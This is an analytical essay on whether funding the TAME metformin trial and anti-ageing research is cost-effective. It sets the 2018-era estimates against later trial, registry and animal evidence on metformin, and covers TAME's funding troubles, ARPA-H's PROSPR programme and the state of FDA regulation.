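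Ascani set out to correct a figure he found incredible, and his own estimate was half as large. In his average case, metformin itself accounts for less than 0.1% of the lives saved, and the icebreaker effect accounts for the rest. By his numbers, bringing LEV forward by 22 hours would save as many people as the drug itself does.

The figures for metformin alone are more useful as a check on Turchin, but they are too favourable because Ascani used statistical power as the chance of success. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, so his calculation assumes that metformin works. If there is only an even chance that it does, $170 becomes $340 and $10,824 becomes about $21,600. His worst case is therefore not an upper limit, though he thought it was probably close to one.

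Fight Aging!'s *Support for Longevity Science is the Most Effective Form of Philanthropy* welcomed Ascani's estimate but objected to its focus on metformin. The blog's writer thought the evidence that metformin slows ageing was terrible, and considered the drug less promising than exercise and eating less. He argued that if even the metformin trial looked like a superb use of money, that was a sign of how urgent ageing is, and donors should fund a better project to fight it. His argument also exposes a weakness in the estimate. Almost none of the estimated benefit depends on metformin, so Ascani's method would find similar cost-effectiveness for any project of the same cost that could plausibly bring LEV forward by a few years.

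### Would the trial bring escape velocity forward?

Ascani calculated the 3.6 years from two guesses. He gave a 12.5 per cent chance, in each of the next eight years, that somebody else would fund the trial or that another event would have the same effect. A donation now gains eight years if that would have happened in the eighth year, seven if in the seventh, and so on down to one. The average gain is therefore 0.125 × (8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), or 4.5 years. He multiplied this by 80 per cent, his probability that the NIH would respond by spending more on ageing or spending it better, to get 3.6.

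The weak step in Ascani's estimate is the assumption that if the FDA recognised ageing a year earlier, longevity escape velocity (LEV) would also arrive a full year earlier, apart from the 20 per cent discount. He acknowledged that research on ageing continues however the FDA classifies it, and that recognition might not be a bottleneck.

A commenter called this "wildly implausible", arguing that progress towards LEV depends mostly on other fields. De Grey's proposals for repairing the body need great advances in stem cells and genetic engineering, which already receive huge sums, and much of the progress within medicine comes from general tools such as computers and gene sequencing. If LEV is many decades away, researchers on ageing who start late can catch up quickly using tools that others have developed by then, so almost all of a head start gained in 2018 would have disappeared.

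The commenter expected AI to automate research before biomedical work reached LEV. This could make the head start worthless, because automated researchers would have little use for what people had found a few years earlier. Approval to treat "ageing" might not help much either. Companies can already seek approval for treating the diseases of ageing, and a trial that counts deaths from all causes has to be larger. Other developments were also said to make later progress easier, but they did not have such massive effects. The commenter thought these points together would cut the benefit by "a couple orders of magnitude".

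Ascani agreed with most of this and conceded that 3.6 years was probably a big overestimate. He still disagreed about AI, expecting biomedicine to reach LEV before AI could automate research. He also thought more money could still speed up neglected areas, such as repairing mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy.

Cutting the 3.6 years a hundredfold, to 13 days, raises the average-case cost per life from $0.12 to about $11, still far below the $1,500 for bed nets. To match that figure, spending $37.5 million on the trial would have to bring LEV forward by only two and a half hours. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or rule out that it is zero. After another reader raised the optimizer's curse, Ascani added a version with probability distributions and warned people not to take the analysis too seriously.

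### Later estimates

Sarah Constantin, who ran a non-profit that tests treatments against ageing, made an estimate for Hourglass Magazine that did not rely on LEV. She estimated that delaying the diseases of ageing by ten years from the age of 50 would avert about 177 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost to illness or early death, worldwide each year.

She then used a model that Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute built for problems that might be easy or extremely hard. In his model, an extra dollar is worth k × B/z, where B is the benefit of solving the problem, z is present spending and k is how tractable the problem is. Constantin let k range from 0.1 to 1, with an average of 0.56. If z includes all research on age-related diseases, about $104 billion, a DALY costs $104 billion / (0.56 × 177 million), or about $1,050. If z includes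 only research on ageing itself, it is a few billion dollars and the cost per DALY falls to $42.

Constantin's conclusion that ageing research was competitive with the best charities even on cautious assumptions is too strong, because she overstated the cost of bed nets. She put it at $437.50 per DALY, but her own inputs of $1,965 for eight DALYs give about $246. At that figure, nets are more cost-effective than ageing research if more than about a fifth of disease-specific research counts as research on ageing. One reader doubted that anyone could draw the boundary so narrowly because, as Ascani's critic had also argued, ageing research depends on advances in other fields. Constantin accepted the point but noted that specialists in ageing had discovered the drugs that kill senescent cells.

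Her estimate offers little support for metformin. She said that if the same money bought only one year's delay in disease, global poverty would probably be the better buy, and one year is what Turchin and Ascani expected from the drug. Turchin disagreed with her estimate, guessing that a ten-year delay would cost at least a trillion dollars. For 10 billion people that is still only $10 per QALY, but he thought trials of simple drugs were much better value. Constantin thought a trillion was far more than necessary.

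Ascani then developed a general framework in 2019. He now measured benefits in QALYs and counted 1,000 for each person who reaches LEV, roughly what a person could expect if their risk of death stayed at the level of someone in their twenties. With 36.5 million deaths from ageing a year, bringing LEV forward by one year is worth 36.5 billion QALYs. He also withdrew part of his earlier estimate, saying he had overrated the chance that metformin's benefit would remain after better therapies arrived.

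The framework includes a proof that this total doesn't depend on how fast treatments spread. Suppose that LEV reaches a quarter of humanity in its first year, half in the second, four fifths in the third and everyone in the fourth. Starting a year earlier prevents an extra 1/4, 1/4, 3/10 and 1/5 of a year's deaths, which add up to one year's deaths. The result holds only if the treatments eventually reach everyone, and a commenter objected that a very expensive technology might remain with a small elite. The proof also doesn't establish how many years, or hours, sooner a given project would bring LEV.

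Others have continued to produce favourable but tentative figures. *Anti-Aging and EA (Recorded Talk)* presents a preliminary analysis that favours donations to the SENS Foundation or Lifespan.io on cost per QALY, though the speaker wanted more research to validate the model.

*Should Effective Altruists Fund Aging Research?*, posted in 2026, calculated how much sooner a donation would have to bring about the defeat of ageing to match bed nets, which save a life for $5,500. Ageing kills about 100,000 people a day, or slightly more than one a second, so a $5,500 donation would do as well if it brought the defeat of ageing forward by one second. The post argued that anyone who doubts $5,500 could do this must also doubt that $173.4 billion would bring it forward by a year.

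One commenter roughly estimated the world's yearly spending on ageing research at $11 billion, so the writer is asking for about 16 years' worth of present funding to gain one year. Scaling the figure down from billions to thousands is valid only if every dollar buys the same amount of progress, and if AI or other fields determine the rate of progress, even the large sum might gain very little. The commenter complained that the paper assumed an answer to the most important question, how much good a dollar does. The writer replied that a revised version would be more compelling but would not address this objection or the commenter's points about neglectedness and tractability.

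## What later evidence says about metformin, the trial and the date

Much of the 2018 argument depended on facts that researchers have since been able to check. The most important is whether metformin slows ageing in people who do not have diabetes. If it doesn't, the drug would save no lives directly, and the only remaining benefit would be the icebreaker effect.

### The study behind the extra year

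Ascani took his figure of one added year mainly from a 2014 study by Bannister and colleagues, which the preprint also cites. Bannister's team used British general practice records, which covered about 180,000 people according to the later review *Beyond Diabetes*. They followed people who had just started treatment for type 2 diabetes with metformin alone, and compared them with similar people without the disease. After adjustment for heart medicines, median survival was 18 per cent longer in the metformin group. Having type 2 diabetes at 50 normally shortens life by about six years, so metformin seemed to more than make up for the disease.

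Keys, Hallas and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin*, point out two features of the design that could have produced this result. Bannister's team stopped following metformin patients once a doctor added a second diabetes drug, so if patients got worse and died later, their deaths did not count against metformin. The comparison group contained only people who never developed diabetes at any point in the records. This could raise the group's death rate, because people who died early had less time to develop diabetes.

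Suppose 1,000 people start without diabetes, 50 die during the study and 40 of the survivors develop diabetes. The true death rate is 5 per cent. If researchers leave out the 40, the rate becomes 50 out of 960, or 5.2 per cent, which is about 4 per cent too high. The two death rates that Ascani took from Bannister differ by only 5 per cent.

Keys had already tried to repeat the study using Danish national registers and four different designs, including a comparison of twins in which only one of each pair had diabetes. In every analysis, people who started on metformin had a death rate 48 to 105 per cent higher than people without diabetes. The Danish and British death rates agreed closely except among the metformin patients, whose rate was 43 per cent lower in Bannister's study. The Danish team looked hard for an explanation for this difference but did not find one.

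Stevenson-Hoare, Leonenko and Escott-Price (2023), in *Comparison of long-term effects of metformin on longevity*, used 20 years of Welsh medical records, while Bannister had five and a half years of data. They matched 129,140 metformin patients with people without diabetes of the same sex and age, with similar histories of smoking, deprivation, cancer and heart disease. They also calculated what they would have found if the study had ended sooner. In the table, a figure below 1 means that patients survived for less time than their matches. Sulphonylureas are an older class of diabetes drugs.

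| Length of study | Metformin | Sulphonylureas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| 2 years | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| 3 years | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 4 years | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 years | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 8 years | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 20 years | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The advantage had disappeared by the third year and become a disadvantage by the fourth. Stevenson-Hoare and colleagues think the early benefit may be real, but that the harm from diabetes later outweighs it. Keys and colleagues suspect that even the early benefit is an artefact, because the Welsh team also chose controls who never became diabetic. In a second analysis, the Welsh team included people who might develop diabetes later. The risk of death was then 69 per cent higher for metformin patients and 59 per cent higher for sulphonylurea patients than for people without the disease.

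This doesn't prove that metformin does nothing, because a diabetic who takes it may die sooner than a healthy person and still live longer than he would have without it. But Turchin had asked his critics how diabetics on metformin could outlive healthy people unless the drug worked, and it now seems most likely that they don't outlive healthy people.

### Cancer, mice and monkeys

Reports that metformin users get less cancer have a similar weakness. Some researchers counted patients as users from diagnosis, although the patients received their first prescription years later. Patients had to survive those years to become users, so the researchers wrongly attributed that survival to the drug. Samy Suissa, a co-author of the 2025 review, found this error in 13 of 24 influential studies. Randomised trials have since tested metformin as an addition to cancer treatment. In the largest, with 3,682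 breast cancer patients, it did no better than a placebo over five years, and a pooled analysis of 22 trials found almost no difference in survival.

Turchin and colleagues also relied on animal experiments, including one in which female mice lived up to 40 per cent longer. The Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging runs at three sites, gave metformin to male and female mice from nine months old, but neither sex lived significantly longer.

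Age at the start of treatment might explain some of the disagreement. Mohammed, Hollenberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of the Evidence That Metformin Is a Putative Anti-Aging Drug*, describe experiments by Anisimov and colleagues in which mice lived 14 per cent longer if they started young. Those that started at nine months gained an insignificant 6 per cent, and those that started at 15 months gained nothing. This would suit the preprint's model, where people take metformin from early in life. But a 2022 analysis of the mouse experiments found no overall gain in lifespan, with or without the government programme's results. (Some of the earlier enthusiasm came from worms, which lived longer on concentrations that Mohammed and colleagues equate with a human dose of about five kilograms a day.)

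The most encouraging animal result comes from a small randomised study in which researchers gave metformin to 12 elderly male monkeys. They reported that several biological signs of ageing had slowed or reversed, and that the animals did better on cognitive tests. They did not report lifespans, and they had no pre-treatment readings for the memory test or for most of the biological measures. Nobody has shown that changing such measures makes an animal or a person live longer.

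MILES, the short human study that Turchin and colleagues valued as a precedent, has the same limitation. Fourteen older people with impaired glucose control took metformin for six weeks, and the activity of 647 genes changed in their muscles and 146 in their fat. Some of those genes help repair DNA. Mohammed and colleagues concluded that metformin can lengthen healthy life, mostly through its effects on metabolism, but that the evidence on lifespan remains controversial.

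### Trials in people without diabetes

The longest human test began as the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial of 3,234 people whose blood sugar was high but below the diabetic range. Over almost three years, metformin cut new cases of diabetes by 31 per cent compared with placebo. The organisers then stopped the placebo, offered everyone help with diet and exercise, and told the metformin group to continue. After about 21 years, 453 people across all three groups had died. The death rate in the metformin group was 0.99 times that in the placebo group, and the two groups did not differ significantly in cancer or heart disease either.

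This is strong evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. About two thirds of the deaths, or 300, would have been in the metformin and placebo groups, which gives a margin of error from roughly 0.8 to 1.25. The 10 per cent cut in mortality that the preprint equates with one added year falls inside that range. The 30 per cent cut that TAME's planners had hoped for falls outside it. However, the metformin group took the drug for only about half of the first 20 years, and some of the placebo group took it too, which would have reduced any difference between the groups. Keys and colleagues reply that the results hardly changed when the trial's researchers adjusted for use outside the study.

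A later trial, MeMeMe, gave metformin to people aged 50 to 79 with metabolic syndrome, a combination of conditions such as high blood pressure and excess weight. According to a 2026 scientific review quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Review of the Present State of Data for Metformin*, metformin cut diabetes by 80 per cent among more than 1,400 participants but had no preventive effect on cancer, heart disease or death. The press release for the same review, Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026), is more positive, and quotes the reviewers as saying that the challenge now is to find the people in whom metformin meaningfully delays decline.

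Frail people do not seem to benefit from metformin. *Metformin and physical performance in older people with probable sarcopenia* (Witham, McDonald, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MET-PREVENT, a trial in 72 people with weak muscles and an average age of 80. After four months, those on metformin walked at 0.57 metres per second and those on a placebo at 0.58. Twelve of the 35 people who took metformin went into hospital, against three of the 36 on placebo. We can't learn much from a trial this small and short about taking the drug for life from a young age. But the hospital admissions are worrying for a pill that Batin and Turchin want healthy people to take. So are two small trials in which metformin reduced the benefits that older adults got from exercise.

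In a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, metformin did not improve the main outcome, but people who took it had a 38 per cent lower risk of an emergency visit, hospital stay or death and a 41 per cent lower risk of long COVID. Two other COVID trials found no benefit. In small trials, metformin reduced pain in arthritic knees. It may be a useful treatment for particular conditions, but these results are weak evidence that it slows ageing as a whole.

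Turchin had agreed that the trial had about a 50% chance of success, which now looks too high. If the chance is 10%, Ascani's average estimate for metformin alone rises from $170 to $1,700 per life, slightly more than the $1,500 the preprint gives for bed nets.

### What happened to TAME

Reports in 2019 that TAME was fully funded were wrong. By 2024 the National Institute on Aging had set aside about $5 million for the trial, which would cost $45 million to $70 million, according to Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*. Philanthropists had also pledged some money, but not enough to cover the rest. In March 2026, Leslie (2026) wrote in *Science*, in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*, that TAME had never started because it lacked funds. That September, Weinreb (2026) still referred to a large trial waiting for money in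 a *Globes* interview with Barzilai.

Turchin and colleagues were right that the trial was short of money and that the market would not fund it. Meanwhile, the American government had begun to pay for trials of other drugs. In February 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds unconventional medical research, chose seven teams for a programme called PROSPR. The programme will spend up to $144 million over five years, and teams must meet research milestones to keep their contracts. ARPA-H wants them to find biomarkers, early measurable changes that predict later health, so that a trial can take one to three years instead of decades.

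The largest planned test of existing drugs, at the University of Texas, will cover rapamycin (which suppresses the immune system), dapagliflozin (an SGLT-2 inhibitor used for diabetes) and semaglutide (the weight-loss drug). UT Health San Antonio's *Barshop Institute to receive up to $38 million from ARPA-H* (2026) describes the participants as generally healthy adults aged 60 to 65. Another team will give an HIV drug or a placebo to at least 200 healthy people in the same age range for 48 weeks. One of its leaders says in Brown University's *With federal award of up to $22 million, researchers to study treatment* (2026) that the goal is "to treat aging itself".

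None of the seven teams has announced a new trial of metformin. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *ARPA-H Contract to Advance Science of Healthy Aging*, Barzilai co-leads a project at Columbia that will analyse data and samples from completed trials of metformin and other drugs. The scientific review quoted by Fight Aging! cites a 2025 interview in which he said that ARPA-H was now handling TAME and that two large trials of similar design might follow, focusing on drugs like semaglutide.

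### Was an icebreaker needed?

Researchers have obtained funding for trials in healthy people without TAME being run first. This counts against the idea that the field could not progress until somebody had tested metformin. TAME's obstacle was money, since the FDA had been willing to discuss the design as early as 2015.

Ascani had assumed that some other event would have the same effect as TAME within eight years of 2018, and the PROSPR awards came in the eighth year. If the awards do have that effect, funding the trial in 2018 might have brought it forward by several years. Escape velocity would not necessarily have come several years sooner as well.

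Regulation has advanced less than TAME's supporters expected. De Grey thought in 2019 that the FDA had roughly accepted the trial's way of measuring ageing. But *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), the Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary of a public meeting that May, reports that the agency still had no approved pathway for a drug against ageing and no accepted measure of success. The FDA's chief scientist, Steven Kozlowski, recalled taking part in the 2015 talks about TAME.

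Speakers at the meeting disagreed about what to measure. David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine defended lifespan as the most credible outcome and suggested that very large trials could compare death rates over shorter periods. Others preferred "intrinsic capacity", which covers movement, thinking, mood, senses and vitality. Testing the 24-cent estimate requires evidence about deaths, so a drug could be approved for improving intrinsic capacity without evidence on whether it saves lives in the preprint's sense.

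FDA staff told people in the field to stop waiting for a perfect framework and bring them a defined product, a defined group of people and a proposed measure. TAME's plan included all three. If the trial had run, it might have forced the agency to decide. This is the best argument that the icebreaker effect was real. The Texas trial may now force a decision, since its organisers also want to establish a route to approval.

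Turchin and colleagues expected TAME to help even if metformin failed, but a warning in their own preprint gives a reason to doubt this. They wrote that early failures in gene therapy created barriers for that field, and that even a very rare complication in a drug against ageing would slow the development of others. After a large, expensive trial in which metformin did nothing, funders might have concluded that the whole approach was hopeless. Given the results since 2018, that was a serious possibility.

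### If radical life extension comes earlier

Batin and Turchin chose 2100 because they took a 2017 survey of AI researchers to imply a probability of about 70 per cent that advanced AI would exist by then. (Turchin made a stronger claim to a critic, that it would almost surely have arrived.) When the organisers repeated the survey in 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2061 in the first survey. AI has advanced quickly since then, so a new survey might well give an even earlier date.

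That is a forecast about AI, and medicine could take longer. Researchers would still have to test the treatments on people, and they haven't agreed how to measure success. Turchin argued in 2023 that evolution tends to make the body's systems last about equally long, so ageing has no single mechanism. He therefore wants combinations of geroprotectors, or tiny AI-controlled repair robots. If he is right, metformin alone was unlikely to do much.

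The preprint's result depends heavily on the date. The table below repeats the corrected survival calculation for the preprint's 2020 generation at a range of dates, with the risk of death still rising by 10 per cent a year.

| Radical life extension arrives | Age of the 2020 generation | Alive without metformin | Extra survivors | Trial cost per survivor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2050 | 30 | 99.6% | 2 million | $27 |
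| 2060 | 40 | 98.8% | 6 million | $10 |
| 2080 | 60 | 91% | 43 million | $1.40 |
| 2100 | 80 | 50% | 179 million | $0.34 |
| 2120 | 100 | 0.6% | 20 million | $3 |

The number of extra survivors from metformin peaks in 2104, when this generation is about 84. In 2060 nearly everyone in the generation would be alive without the drug, and by 2120 nearly everyone would be dead even with it. Turchin and colleagues describe 2100 as a rather late date, but it is close to the peak.

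Real populations contain people of all ages, which makes the date matter less. If a woman born in 1980 starts taking metformin at 60, in 2040, around when Turchin thought it might reach developing countries, her chance of reaching 80 rises from 54.9 to 58.3 per cent. That gain is almost as large as the one people born in 2020 would get by 2100 from taking it all their lives. But the calculation assumes that metformin lowers the risk of death as soon as someone starts taking it, at any age. If people have to start young, as Anisimov's mice did, hardly anyone who is old in 2060 would benefit.
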